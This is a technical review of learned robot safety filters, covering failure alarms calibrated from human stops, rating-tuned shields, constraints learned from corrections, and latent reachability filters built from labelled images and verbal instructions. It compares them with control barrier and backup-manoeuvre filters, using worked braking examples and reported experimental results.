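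The team also compared their method with standard classifiers. A random forest that gave safe and unsafe runs equal weight did about as well, while support vector machines and neural networks did worse. The paper reports these results as curves over the full range of miss rates. It gives no false alarm rate for the 50-run test, so it is unclear how many of those runs the alarm ended needlessly.

In the second test, the policy was a neural network that flew a simulated quadcopter through a gate using camera images. One author watched videos of 200 flights and stopped 45 that seemed unlikely to make it through. The team tried four encodings that each reduced an image to 400 numbers. In each of 20 random splits, they built the alarm from 30 stopped and 100 safe flights and tested it on the rest. The average miss rate stayed below ε with all four encodings.

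The encodings with the fewest false alarms were principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images vary most, and a nonlinear version of it. Both did better than an autoencoder trained on the same safe flights and CLIP, a large pretrained image model. Feldman and colleagues suggest that more complex encoders might do better with more data. Each check took 0.4 to 24 milliseconds on average, depending on the encoding.

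### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is for average agreement with one labeller about one policy's failures. The average is over repeated data collections, so an unlucky set of 25 stops can give a miss rate above 20%.

It also reflects physical safety only if the labels do. If the labeller overrates the brakes and stops runs too late to prevent a collision, an alarm trained on those stops may be just as late. Labels from simulated collisions avoid this problem only if the simulator is accurate and the stored states come from early enough in the run.

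Two people labelling the runs may disagree about what is unsafe. Feldman and colleagues propose building a region from each person's stops and checking how many of the other person's stops it contains. If both regions contain about the expected share, the engineer can pool the data. Otherwise, the engineer can keep the regions separate and, if the robot has to satisfy both people, issue a warning in either region. The team did not test this with different labellers. In both experiments that used human labels, one of the authors did the labelling.

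Changed conditions can also break the guarantee. In another simulation, the drone started in either half of a room with four pillars, and the team chose a miss rate of 5%. When all the recorded runs had started in the lower half, the alarm missed many more failures as more test runs started in the upper half. The miss rate stayed near 5% for every mix of starting points when a quarter of the recorded runs had started in the upper half. The alarm can therefore remain reliable when some kinds of failure become more common, as long as the recorded runs include some of each kind.

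The theory is more pessimistic. The share of failures that the region catches is at least

1 − ε − (N/(N + 1)) · (2δ − δ²)

where δ is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of failures. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of states. If one kind of failure grows from 25% to 50% of the total, δ can be as large as 0.25. With ε = 5% and N = 25, the guaranteed share then drops from 95% to 53%.

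Other methods keep adjusting the threshold while the robot is in use. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) does this with learned Hamilton-Jacobi values, and *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* uses occasional expert labels.

### Why avoiding the region breaks the guarantee

If the robot always avoids the warning region, all of its remaining failures happen outside it, where there is no warning. The miss rate can then reach 100%, because the changed policy fails in different places from the policy the person labelled.

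Feldman and colleagues tested several ways of using the region to change the policy, with ε = 10% and 25 recorded collisions:

| Policy | Runs that collided |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 52% |
| Switch to a recovery policy when a learned risk estimate is high | 50% |
| Avoid the region at almost any cost | 32% |
| Avoid the region unless the detour costs too much | 30% |
| Switch to a recorded safe run after a warning | 14% |

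When the planner simply avoided the region, the drone collided with the corners of the obstacles instead. The learned risk estimate, taken from an earlier method, stayed low even in runs that crashed. The team suspects the recovery policy led the drone into states unlike the training data. They also note that the earlier method normally learns from several hundred failures and then improves through further practice, so having only 25 failures put it at a disadvantage.

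The best approach, which Feldman and colleagues recommend, leaves the original policy alone until there is a warning:

1. The drone flies with the original policy and checks every state in its current plan.
2. If a planned state lies in the region, the drone steers toward the nearest recorded safe run that stayed out of the region. While doing so, it treats the region as an obstacle.
3. It returns to the original policy once it is close to the safe run and the time of the predicted trouble has passed, or after a fixed time limit.

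Until the first warning, the drone flies just as it did in the labelled runs, so the alarm stays calibrated. Feldman and colleagues use the bound εβ as a heuristic for collisions after a warning, assuming that a drone following a recorded safe run will rarely crash. The bound does not strictly apply to these collisions, because the recovery can fail.

In the test above, the heuristic predicted a collision rate of at most 5.2%, but the observed rate was 14%. Over 20 data collections and 500 runs for each value of ε, though, the collision rates were close to εβ. The heuristic seems reasonable on average, but an engineer who collects data only once could get a considerably higher collision rate than it predicts.

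### Thirty flights with a real quadcopter

For the hardware test, one author watched 100 simulated flights through a digital copy of a real room and stopped 52 of them because the drone flew too low over the table or tried to go under it, passed through a ladder, or came too close to a gate. The team used a policy that already avoided obstacles to some extent, because a version without any avoidance almost always crashed and left no safe runs to return to. They set ε to 9.6% to make εβ 5%. By the ranking rule, the threshold was the 48th smallest of the 52 scores.

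A real quadcopter then ran the modified policy 30 times, five times for each of six start-goal pairs. It flew higher over the table, did not get stuck near the gate, and went around the ladder instead of through it.

During each flight, the team also tracked the smallest ε for which the drone's current state would lie outside the region. A value above 9.6% means the drone is in the region. In simulation, the value always stayed below this limit under the modified policy. In the real flights it mostly did, with a few exceptions that the team attributes to differences between the simulated and real drone. In one flight, the value jumped as the drone headed for the middle of the ladder, but the drone then moved right and avoided it.

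These flights show that the method can run on a real drone and change the drone's behaviour as intended. They are weak evidence for the 5% target, because a policy with exactly that failure rate would fail only about once or twice in 30 flights. The team compared the method with the original policy only in simulation and did not count false alarms.

### Shields that people's ratings adjust

A region built around stopped states can take almost any shape, but it gives little information about places where nobody has stopped the robot. If engineers already know what form a constraint should take, such as a minimum distance, they only need people's feedback to set one or two numbers. A rating is enough to do that, and it can also show that the robot is too careful.

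Marta, Pek and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Feedback Shield Synthesis for Perceived Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adjust a shield, a safety filter that limits which actions a policy may take while it learns. They argue that formal verification usually makes robots too cautious because it assumes that the environment is adversarial. Reachability analysis makes the same assumption about disturbances. Marta and colleagues aim instead for behaviour that people perceive as safe.

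The method trains a policy by reinforcement learning under the current shield in an inner loop. In an outer loop, it shows people example runs of the policy, collects ratings from "very unsafe" to "very safe", and uses them to update the shield's parameter θ. This parameter is the minimum distance from people for a mobile robot and the maximum use of the main engine for a simulated lunar lander.

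Pek (2022), in *Correcting learned robot policies with human feedback*, describes the update. A rating of "fine" counts as a vote for the current estimate of what people want, and other ratings count as votes for higher or lower values. The average and spread of the votes define a normal distribution. The method draws n samples from this distribution and combines them with its previous belief about θ. If that belief has mean μ₀ and variance σ₀², and the samples have mean x̄ and variance σ², the new variance and mean are

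σ₁² = 1 / (n/σ² + 1/σ₀²)

μ₁ = σ₁² · (μ₀/σ₀² + n·x̄/σ²)

Suppose the robot starts with a minimum distance of 0.5 m and a standard deviation of 0.2 m, and four samples average 0.9 m with the same standard deviation. The updated minimum distance is 0.82 m, with a standard deviation of 0.09 m. The two loops repeat until the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between distributions, is small enough.

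However, n is the number of samples drawn from the fitted distribution, not the number of people who gave ratings. Drawing 40 samples instead of four would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.03 m without any new feedback. A small standard deviation therefore does not by itself show that many people agree.

In the lunar lander test, simulated raters considered engine use above 85% unsafe. The parameter converged to the best value, and the lander learned better than without a shield. The parameter still converged when half of the feedback was random, but needed more training episodes. Marta and colleagues also ran two user studies with a mobile robot that had to reach a goal without running into people. They report that the method converged to policies that people perceived as safe and could collect feedback on several policies at once.

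This is evidence about perceived safety. If people rate a dangerously small distance as "very safe", the update will make it even smaller. An engineer who also wants physical safety can use the robot's stopping distance to set a minimum θ that ratings cannot lower.

### A drone that adjusts its braking and distance

*Increasing perceived safety in motion planning for human-drone interaction* (van Waveren, Rudling and colleagues, 2023) updates a drone's maximum deceleration and its minimum distance from a person, using that person's ratings of how safe the drone seems. Both are parameters of a control barrier function, which slows the drone as it nears the edge of a safe set.

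For a drone flying straight at someone who stands still, the simplest boundary with these two parameters is

d = D + v²/(2a)

where D is the minimum distance and a is the maximum deceleration. This is the boundary of the supervisor who underrates the robot's brakes and wants a margin. A lower limit on deceleration makes the drone brake earlier and more gently.

As with McPherson and colleagues' prior, ratings cannot make the drone physically unsafe in this simple case if a never exceeds the deceleration the drone can achieve and D is never negative. A constraint with these limits is therefore better suited to personal preferences than a shield with an unrestricted distance.

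Van Waveren and colleagues tested the drone with 15 people, each of whom experienced every condition. Adjusting the parameters for each person improved perceived safety. This fits the variety McPherson and colleagues found among supervisors, although 15 people are too few to show how widely preferences differ. People may also get used to a robot, as they did in Pereira and colleagues' experiment, so such studies need to vary the order of the conditions.

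### Learning from the direction of a correction

People rate a run after it ends. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead lets them correct the robot while it moves. The method uses only the direction of a correction, such as "left" or "up", because people often correct too much or too little.

The constraint applies to the short plan ξ that the robot makes at each step in model predictive control. It has the form

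g(ξ) = φ₀(ξ) + θ₁φ₁(ξ) + … + θ_rφ_r(ξ) ≤ 0

where the φ's are features that the engineer chooses, such as functions of the robot's position, and the θ's are weights that the robot has to learn. The planner minimises

B(ξ) = J(ξ) − γ·ln(−g(ξ))

Here J is the plan's task cost, and γ sets how strongly the planner avoids the constraint boundary. The second term grows without limit as g approaches zero from below.

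The robot starts with a range of possible weights, and each correction rules some of them out. Xie and colleagues assume that corrections, on average, point in a direction that would lower B under the person's own weights, and that people correct the robot before they consider its plan unsafe. The method therefore discards any weights for which the correction would raise B or the current plan would already be unsafe.

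Suppose the only weight is a minimum gap D. The person wants 1.5 m, but the robot is trying 1 m. If the person pushes the robot back when its next planned step is at 1.6 m, the method keeps values of D from 1 to 1.6 m. If the person waits until the next step is at 1.4 m, the method keeps only values from 1 to 1.4 m and permanently discards the correct value. Late corrections can make the robot treat an unsafe distance as safe. People can also use an emergency stop, which resets the robot without changing the weights.

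After each correction, the robot tries the weights at the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits into the remaining set. The next cut passes through that point, so it removes at least 1/r of the remaining volume, or at least half when there are two weights. Xie and colleagues use this to prove an upper limit on the number of corrections, provided that the starting range contains suitable weights and the assumptions hold. If the range contains no suitable weights, the estimate moves to the edge of the range, so the engineer can tell that the range is wrong.

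In a simulated pendulum task, the starting range was a square with an area of 64, and the target was a disc with a radius of 0.02. The square is about 51,000 times as large as the disc, so 16 halvings are enough. (Xie and colleagues give a limit of 17.28, which leaves out the π in the disc's area.) Simulated users needed 11.8 corrections on average, compared with 240 for a method that also used the size of each correction.

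Fifteen people then taught robots in two computer games and on real hardware:

| Task | Successful trials | Corrections per successful trial |
|---|---|---|
| Fly a simulated drone through a gate | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Move a simulated arm through a slot | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Pour water with a real arm while it moves | 84.0% | 6.9 |

In the drone game, a trial succeeded if the drone flew through the gate to its target six times in a row without a collision. In the pouring task, people corrected the arm by pushing it, and a trial succeeded if more than 50 g of water ended up in the sink. Water spilled elsewhere did not count against a trial, so the 84.0% success rate measures how often the arm learned to pour, even if it also spilled some.

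Xie and colleagues attribute most failures to corrections in the wrong direction. One user began by sending the drone up when it needed to go down, and later corrections could not undo the mistake. The researchers suggest making the cuts less strict or filtering out implausible corrections, but have not tested either.

A robot can also succeed in its trials without learning most of a constraint. All the targets in the drone game were higher than the gate, so the drone tended to fly too high and people mostly corrected it near the gate's top edge. The learned boundary matched that edge but not the bottom one. A drone sent to a target below the gate would fail, even after many safe flights to the higher targets.

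## Learning failure conditions from labelled images and verbal instructions

In Xie and colleagues' work, users could teach a robot only constraints built from features that an engineer had chosen in advance. That works for a gate or a slot, but for a robot that lifts an open bag of sweets, the engineer would need a formula that calculates how far the bag is from spilling, given the grip, the folds of the bag and the position of every sweet. Nobody has such a formula, and cameras cannot see most of the sweets. But anyone can tell from a photograph of the table whether sweets have spilled.

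In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy build a latent safety filter. People label what a failure looks like, and reachability analysis identifies which earlier situations lead to one.

### Reachability inside a world model

The method has four steps:

1. Train a world model on recordings of camera images and robot actions. The model's encoder compresses each image into a latent, a list of numbers that describes it. Its transition model predicts the next latent from the current one and an action. This step needs no labels, and the recordings can include successes, random movements and failures.
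2. Label the recorded images as safe or failed.
3. Train a classifier on the latents of the labelled images and use it as the margin function ℓ.
4. Solve the discounted safety equation, with the transition model in place of the robot's dynamics.

The classifier's training loss is

average over safe images of max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) + average over failed images of max(0, δ + ℓ(z))

where z is the latent and δ is a positive constant. The loss is zero when every safe image scores at least δ and every failed image scores at most −δ. Without δ, a classifier that gave every image a score of zero would also have no loss.

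People give yes-or-no labels because it is far harder to say for each image how close the robot is to failure, as Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*. A margin learned from these labels jumps at the edge of the failure set and is almost flat elsewhere. If the braking robot learned ℓ from photographs labelled "contact" or "no contact", V at 2 m/s would be about as high with a gap of 0.41 m as with a gap of 3 m. The label "no contact" would be correct in both cases, but V would barely show that the robot is 1 cm from the unsafe set when the gap is 0.41 m.

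The equation for V is the discounted one that Fisac and colleagues proposed, except that it averages V over the possible next latents, since some world models predict a range of them. This is more lenient than the original game, which assumes the worst-case disturbance. Suppose an action leads to a state with V = 1 nine times in ten and to a state with V = −1 otherwise. The average is 0.8, so the action counts as safe, even though it makes failure unavoidable one time in ten. The researchers note that an engineer could use the worst of several sampled predictions instead.

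A reinforcement learning algorithm solves the equation by trying out actions in the world model. In the first experiment, each imagined run started from a recorded image and lasted 25 steps, because longer runs could drift too far from the training data. The robot doesn't need to fail again in reality while it learns V, but the recordings must include some failures, because a model trained without any examples of spills cannot predict them.

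The robot predicts the latent that the nominal policy's next action would lead to. If V at that latent is at or below a threshold ε, the robot takes its safest action instead. The team set ε to 0.4 in one experiment and 0.3 in another to allow for errors. A positive threshold also offsets some of the optimism that discounting causes. In the earlier example, where the margin drops from 1 to −1, raising ε from 0 to 0.4 lengthens the warning from 68 steps to 119 at γ = 0.99.

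### A test with a known answer

The first experiment used the Dubins car and its round obstacle, for which a grid solver can compute the true unsafe set. The world model learned from 2,000 runs with random steering. It received the car's heading and pictures of the scene, but not the car's position. For comparison, the team trained a second network on the true state.

The filter that used pictures had an F1 score of 0.984, and the one that used the true state scored 0.987. This score combines the share of safe states that a filter recognises with the share of its "safe" labels that are correct, and a perfect filter scores 1. According to the paper, the picture-based filter labelled about 1.4% of unsafe states safe, compared with 5% for the other, but it also rejected more safe states, 2.7% compared with 1%. When the team started the car in 250 states from which it could still avoid the obstacle,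 the picture-based filter's safest policy succeeded in 240, and the other filter's policy did so in 246.

The researchers then repeated the training with recordings in which the car only drove straight or turned left. The new filter was too cautious, treating states as unsafe if the car could escape from them only by turning right. If the recordings had instead left out a way to crash, the filter would not have been cautious enough.

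### Toppled blocks

In the second experiment, a simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch, push and tilt the red blocks as long as neither fell over. A collision check would be useless here because it would forbid the contact the task requires.

Halfway through one recorded 28-step run, the arm had pushed the red blocks hard enough that they were going to fall. Of the images that the team checked, the classifier marked only the one from step 28 as a failure, with the blocks lying on the table. But V was already negative at step 14. The failure label covered only fallen blocks, so it took reachability analysis to identify that the wobbling ones were bound to fall.

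So nobody has to stop the run early enough or guess how many steps to go back, as Feldman and colleagues' method requires.

The nominal policy was trained by reinforcement learning with a penalty for toppling a red block, but still toppled one in 36% of 50 runs. The team compared the latent filter with SQRL, an earlier method that estimates the discounted risk of a future failure and overrides the policy when that risk exceeds a threshold. Both methods used the same world model and classifier.

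| Filter | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Tightening SQRL's threshold prevented three more failures but left 33 more runs unfinished. The researchers conclude that their latent filter is less sensitive to tuning, but the table doesn't test this because they report the filter at only one threshold. At that threshold, it prevented eight of the 18 failures and left no runs unfinished. Ten failures remained, so the learned filter is far from guaranteeing safety.

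### Spilled sweets

The researchers labelled images by hand only in the third experiment, marking where spills occurred. A real robot arm had to handle an open bag of Skittles, and spilling even one counted as a failure. The world model was trained on 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of careful lifts and 150 of lifts that spilled.

To get a policy that spilled reliably, the team recorded 100 demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the Skittles in. A policy trained on these demonstrations spilled in 11 of 15 runs with an unsealed bag (73%). With the filter, it spilled in four of 15 (27%), and in three of those it spilled a single Skittle. In the fourth, it spilled 24% of the bag's contents, whereas the unfiltered policy often spilled about 85%.

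These numbers cover only runs in which the robot grasped the bag, and they don't show how often it then lifted the bag. A robot can avoid spilling by never lifting the bag. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* reports that, in a later test with a similar bag, this kind of filter prevented the spill but also stopped the lift. However, the filter does not block every lift. A second policy, trained on careful demonstrations, lost one Skittle in 15 runs with the filter and one in 15 without it. When a person steered the arm, the filter stopped a sharp pull on the closed end and slowed sideways movements with the same grip, but allowed a lift by the open end.

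The filter also prevented spills from green and purple Skittles bags and on a black tablecloth, none of which were in its training data. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar to those in the training data, while the transition model could not predict that they would move differently.

### Who can label the images

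Hand-labelling is slow, and Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy suggest that a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, could do it instead. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) tested eleven such models on 250 failed and 250 safe images from simulated robot tasks. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, labelled 76% of the images correctly but recognised only 56% of the failures. RoboBrain2.0-32B recognised 86% of the failures but mislabelled 64% of the safe images as failures.

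The test was hard because an object counted as disturbed if the robot had moved it at all, and a single image doesn't show where the object stood before. The newest model tested was GPT-5.5, so later models may do better. But for a safety filter, missed failures are more dangerous than false alarms. If the labels leave out half of the spills, the failure set will omit them too, and V will classify the states that lead to them as safe.

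Human labellers can also mark only what the image shows. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. A filter that used only colour images let the wax overheat in 85% of 20 trials, while one that also used an infrared camera always lifted the pan in time. An encoder can also lose a visible hazard when it compresses the image. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) show in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* that a filter can block fewer safe actions if it has its own encoder, trained on the safety labels.

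### Adding a forbidden area by instruction

Labelled images fix the failure set before the robot starts work. But a homeowner may want a cleaning robot to keep off the exercise mat only while someone is using it. Santos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, let people add such areas while the robot is driving:

1. The person gives an instruction, such as "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape".
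2. OWLv2, a vision-language model that finds objects from a description, draws a box around the matching part of the camera image.
3. The robot uses its depth camera to project the box onto the floor, and adds that area to the failure set. The margin at each point becomes the smaller of the old margin and the distance to the new area.
4. A grid solver updates V, starting from the old solution.

The last step suits this kind of change well because enlarging the failure set can only lower V, and in that case Herbert and colleagues' theorem guarantees an exact answer. If someone lifted a restriction, the theorem would guarantee only a conservative answer. The published update only adds areas to the failure set, so a box drawn around the wrong object also stays in it.

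In this method, a person decides what counts as failure, and reachability analysis is then used to calculate whether the robot can physically avoid it. Driving over a rug isn't dangerous, but once the rug is in the failure set, the filter treats it the same way as a wall.

The wording affects how well the area matches what the person meant. In a simulated home gym, "floormat and weights" produced an area 0.83 times the true size, while "exercise station" produced one that was 4.04 times the true size and covered most of the room. In a simulated hallway, however, four descriptions of a rug all produced areas of about the right size.

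The team then compared four ways of driving in simulation and three of them on a real robot. The planner in all four avoided obstacles by giving them a high penalty.

| Method | Simulated gym | Simulated hallway | Real robot and caution tape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner without the instruction | Entered the exercise area | Drove over the rug | Crossed the taped area, 17.6 s |
| Planner with the instruction | Collided | Drove over the rug | Collided |
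| Planner with a safety filter but without the instruction | Entered the exercise area | Drove over the rug | Not tested |
| Planner with the instruction and a safety filter | Avoided the area | Avoided the rug | Avoided the area, 26.2 s |

Each result appears to describe a single run, so the table shows what can happen rather than how often. The second row is the most informative because its robot had the same information about the forbidden area as the robot in the last row. It often detected the area only when it was already close, and could not turn fast enough or find another route. The filter uses V, which accounts for how quickly the robot can turn, but it had to control the robot for 62% of that run to keep it off the rug.

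The filter may not keep the robot out of an area if the instruction comes too late. In the gym, Santos and colleagues gave the instruction 6, 9 or 12 seconds into the run. The filtered robot avoided the area when instructed at 6 or 9 seconds, but at 12 seconds it entered the area and then steered out as fast as it could. Updating V took 3 seconds, in which a robot at its top speed of 1 m/s covers 3 m. If it slowed to its minimum speed of 0.1 m/s until the update finished, it would cover only 0.3 m. A faster solver, such as Weekly and Bayen's, would also shorten this distance.

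### Instructions about speed and care

An instruction such as "move slowly on the carpet" limits the robot's speed, which a box on the floor cannot represent. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) uses a language model to turn each instruction into a short form with fields for the kind of constraint, the object, a buffer distance, and limits on speed and turning. A person can read and check the form. GPT-4o filled it in correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked the user to clarify in the other eight.

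Each form then becomes a margin function. For "don't go under the table", the margin is the distance to the area beneath the table. For "be extra careful near the stairs", the margin is the larger of the distance to the stairs and the amount by which the robot is below its speed limit, so the robot fails only if it is both too close and too fast. Labels on single images could not teach this constraint, because a photograph doesn't show speed.

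Feng and colleagues also outline objects more tightly than a box does. When told to avoid an object such as a rug or a swimming pool, their simulated robot respected the constraint in every trial, compared with 70% of trials when it located objects with Santos and colleagues' boxes. An oversized failure set kept the robot from its goal in 5% of trials with the tighter outlines and 45% with the boxes. Both versions used the same filter, so the difference comes from the outlines.

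At each step, that filter simulates a set of random control sequences over a short horizon and keeps the one whose smallest margin is largest, instead of computing V for every state. So a new instruction takes effect as soon as the robot has located the object, without a 3-second update. But the filter no longer guarantees that a safe action will always remain available. The researchers argue that this matters little for a slow robot that can brake within a few steps.

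Vague instructions gave the poorest results. With "be extra careful near stairs" and "fruits can fall from the trees", the robot never broke the constraint but failed to reach its goal in four out of ten trials.

### A filter that takes the constraint as an input

Santos and colleagues can recompute V during a run because their robot has only three state variables. A filter for sweets or blocks uses latents of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so relearning V for every new constraint would take far too long. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) instead train one filter for many constraints. The user supplies a photograph of what should not happen, and the filter computes V(z; c), where c is the latent of that photograph.

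The margin function measures how much the current situation differs from the photograph:

ℓ(z; c) = −similarity(P(z), P(c))

The projector P is a small network that keeps only the information relevant to the failure. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the projector's two outputs, so it runs from −1 to 1. A state counts as a failure if ℓ is at or below a threshold δ. During training, the algorithm picks random images from the recordings and treats each one as a constraint, so that the filter learns to avoid any of them.

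The engineer sets δ by conformal calibration on pairs of images that should count as the same failure, so that the filter misses a new matching pair with probability at most α. Changing δ later does not require retraining, because it only shifts ℓ, and therefore V, by a constant.

For the Dubins car, Agrawal and colleagues tested 50 constraint images, each forbidding a circle with a radius of 0.5 m around the pictured position. The adaptable filter's F1 score of 0.971 was close to the 0.980 of a latent filter trained on one fixed circle, but it labelled 8.2% of unsafe states safe, twice the other filter's 4.1%. The calibration aimed to miss at most 0.5% of matching pairs, but it covers only the similarity score, not the errors that arise when reinforcement learning turns that score into V.

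Without the projector, the filter labelled 48% of unsafe states as safe. The world model's latents describe the whole image, and two images can be mostly alike even when the car is in different places. However, projected latents should not replace the original ones everywhere. The projector keeps the car's position but discards its heading. Position is enough to recognise a failure, but the unsafe set also depends on heading. When the team computed V from projected latents alone, the safest policy avoided failure from only 50% of the safe starting states, compared with 92% for the full method.

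In a test with a real robot arm that used a brush to sweep chocolates across a table, users marked a region as forbidden by showing a photograph of chocolates in it. In 30 replayed sweeps toward such regions, the chocolates were inside the forbidden region in fewer than 2% of recorded states. The team also trained three fixed filters for three regions. When the photograph showed a place between two of those regions, all three fixed filters missed it, but the adaptable filter did not. Reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 made the arm keep the chocolates farther away.

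With a photograph, a user can only forbid positions of objects, because the projector learned from 300 recordings labelled with object positions and compares only those. A photograph of a broken chocolate would forbid the place where the chocolate lies, not the breakage. The method also handles only constraints that resemble images the world model was trained on.

Tabbara and colleagues specify the constraint with a sentence instead of a photograph. Their filter takes its latent from a vision-language-action model that processes the camera images together with an instruction such as "avoid the milk box", so changing the instruction can change V even if the scene stays the same. In training, they computed the margin from distances measured in the simulator because the vision-language models were not reliable enough to judge failures.

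In a simulated task where a robot arm had to move a block past a milk box, a wine bottle and a book, the filter reduced collisions with the named objects from 76% to 46% of the 50 scenes, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. A version that received the exact positions of the objects also collided in 46% of scenes, so better vision alone might not make this robot much safer.

The verbal instruction affected the filter's behaviour. When the nominal controller steered the arm toward an object named in the instruction, the arm touched it in 26% of trials, compared with 74% when it steered toward one the instruction didn't mention. For objects that were not in the training data, such as a moka pot, the rates were 52% and 60%.

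## Making the robot stay inside the safe set

A safety filter turns V into commands for the robot. Most of the filters described so far use the simplest method, which is to follow the nominal policy until V falls to a threshold and then switch to the safest control. A filter can also correct commands gradually, or keep checking that an escape manoeuvre would still work. All three designs can keep the robot inside the same safe set, but they differ in when and how strongly they intervene.

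### Switching at the edge

*Safety with Agency* calls the switching design a last-resort filter. When the robot approaches a person at 2 m/s, the filter does not intervene until the gap shrinks to 0.4 m, and then it applies full braking at 5 m/s².

Real controllers act at intervals. If the filter checks every 0.1 s, a robot coasting at 2 m/s loses 0.2 m of V between checks, so a filter that switches only at V = 0 can act 0.2 m too late. Engineers therefore set the filter to switch at a small positive value of V, or have it test the state that the next action would lead to, as the Skittles filter did.

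Switching gives the nominal policy as much freedom as safety allows, but the safest control ignores the task. After full braking, the robot stands still with V no higher than before, so it stays there as long as the nominal policy keeps outputting commands to drive forward. The jump from no braking to full braking can also startle people nearby.

### Braking before the edge

A control barrier function spreads the intervention over a longer approach. The filter accepts a command only if

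dV/dt ≥ −αV

where α is a positive number that the engineer chooses, in units of 1/s. V may fall quickly while it is large, more slowly as it nears zero, and not at all once it is zero.

For the braking robot, V = d − v²/(2a), and V changes at the rate −v + uv/a when the robot brakes at the rate u. The condition becomes

−v + uv/a ≥ −αV, or u ≥ a − aαV/v

The robot's acceleration may be at most −a + aαV/v. At a gap of 1 m and a speed of 2 m/s, V is 0.6 m. With α = 1, the robot must brake at 5 − 5 × 0.6/2 = 3.5 m/s² or harder. With α = 5, it may accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s².

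The robot may hold its speed as long as v ≤ αV, which gives the gap at which each filter starts to brake:

| Filter | Starts to brake from 2 m/s at | Braking required at 1 m and 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier, α = 1 | 2.4 m | 3.5 m/s² |
| Barrier, α = 5 | 0.8 m | None |
| Switching at V = 0 | 0.4 m | None |

Full braking satisfies the condition from every state in the safe set, because a − aαV/v never exceeds a when V is not negative. α therefore affects only how gently the robot approaches the edge of the set, not which states it can safely occupy. As α grows, the barrier filter behaves more like the switching filter.

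Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the nominal policy's. For the braking robot, this is the larger of the nominal braking and the required braking. For a robot with several motors, the filter has to minimise a squared distance subject to the condition. If the robot's dynamics are linear in the control, as they usually are for forces and torques, the condition is linear too. The problem is then a quadratic program, which a computer can usually solve at every control step.

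The method fails if the engineer picks an unsuitable function. Suppose we use the gap d in place of V. The gap changes at the rate −v, which doesn't depend on the braking. With a 1 m gap, a speed of 2 m/s and α = 1, the condition would be −2 ≥ −1, which no command can make true. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) warns that a function can correctly mark the permitted states and still leave the robot with no command within its control limits that satisfies the condition. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial on safety filters, says the barrier has to confine the robot to a viable set. An exact V confines the robot to such a set by construction.

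### Keeping a backup manoeuvre available

An engineer who already knows a manoeuvre that works, such as braking to a stop, can avoid computing V for every state. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three filters built on this idea. Each needs a backup policy and a set of safe states in which that policy can keep the robot, such as standing still clear of the person. A state is recoverable if starting the backup policy immediately would bring the robot into that set within a fixed time, without a failure on the way.

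For the robot on the line, full braking recovers every state in the physical safe set if the filter simulates enough time. Stopping from 2 m/s takes 0.4 s. If the filter simulates only 0.2 s, it rejects any speed above 1 m/s, even with the person 10 m away. A gentle backup that brakes at 2.5 m/s² also recovers fewer states, because the robot needs 0.8 m to stop from 2 m/s.

The three filters use the backup differently:

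- A backup control barrier function applies the barrier condition along the simulated backup manoeuvre and picks the permitted command closest to the nominal one. The robot never has to carry out the backup itself.
- Model predictive shielding simulates the nominal policy for one control interval, followed by the backup. If this is safe, the nominal policy runs for that interval. Otherwise the backup takes over.
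- Gatekeeper runs the same check for many possible switching times and keeps the nominal policy in charge until the latest one that works.

Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the nominal policy run in every state where model predictive shielding does, and sometimes in more. Suppose a robot wants to cross a corridor ahead of an oncoming cart, and its backup is to stop. Stopping halfway would leave it in the cart's path, so model predictive shielding makes it wait at the side. Gatekeeper can find that the robot would be safe if it drove for another two seconds and then stopped, so it lets the robot cross. It has to simulate the nominal policy for those two seconds, which is difficult if the policy steers by camera. *Predictive Semantic Safety* points out that the filter also has to compare each point of the manoeuvre with where the cart will be then.

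A robot can have more than one backup manoeuvre, such as braking and swerving. The states from which it can recover by braking or swerving still form a viable set, because the robot can use whichever one works. *SafeSpace* (2026) combines safe sets from several backup barrier functions.

Backup controllers also allow a compromise between switching and gradual correction. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), on barrier functions for the VISTA F-16 jet, describes a filter that blends a human or AI pilot's command with a backup controller's. The filter uses the pilot's command when the jet is far inside the safe set and the backup's command when it reaches the edge.

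### When the robot can respect a perceived boundary

People draw their boundaries according to the robot they imagine, but the real robot has to stay inside them. If a supervisor believes that the robot brakes at b, their value function is V_b = d − v²/(2b). Its rate of change is −v + uv/b, so the barrier condition is

u ≥ b − bαV_b/v

At the edge of the supervisor's set, V_b is zero and the robot has to brake at b.

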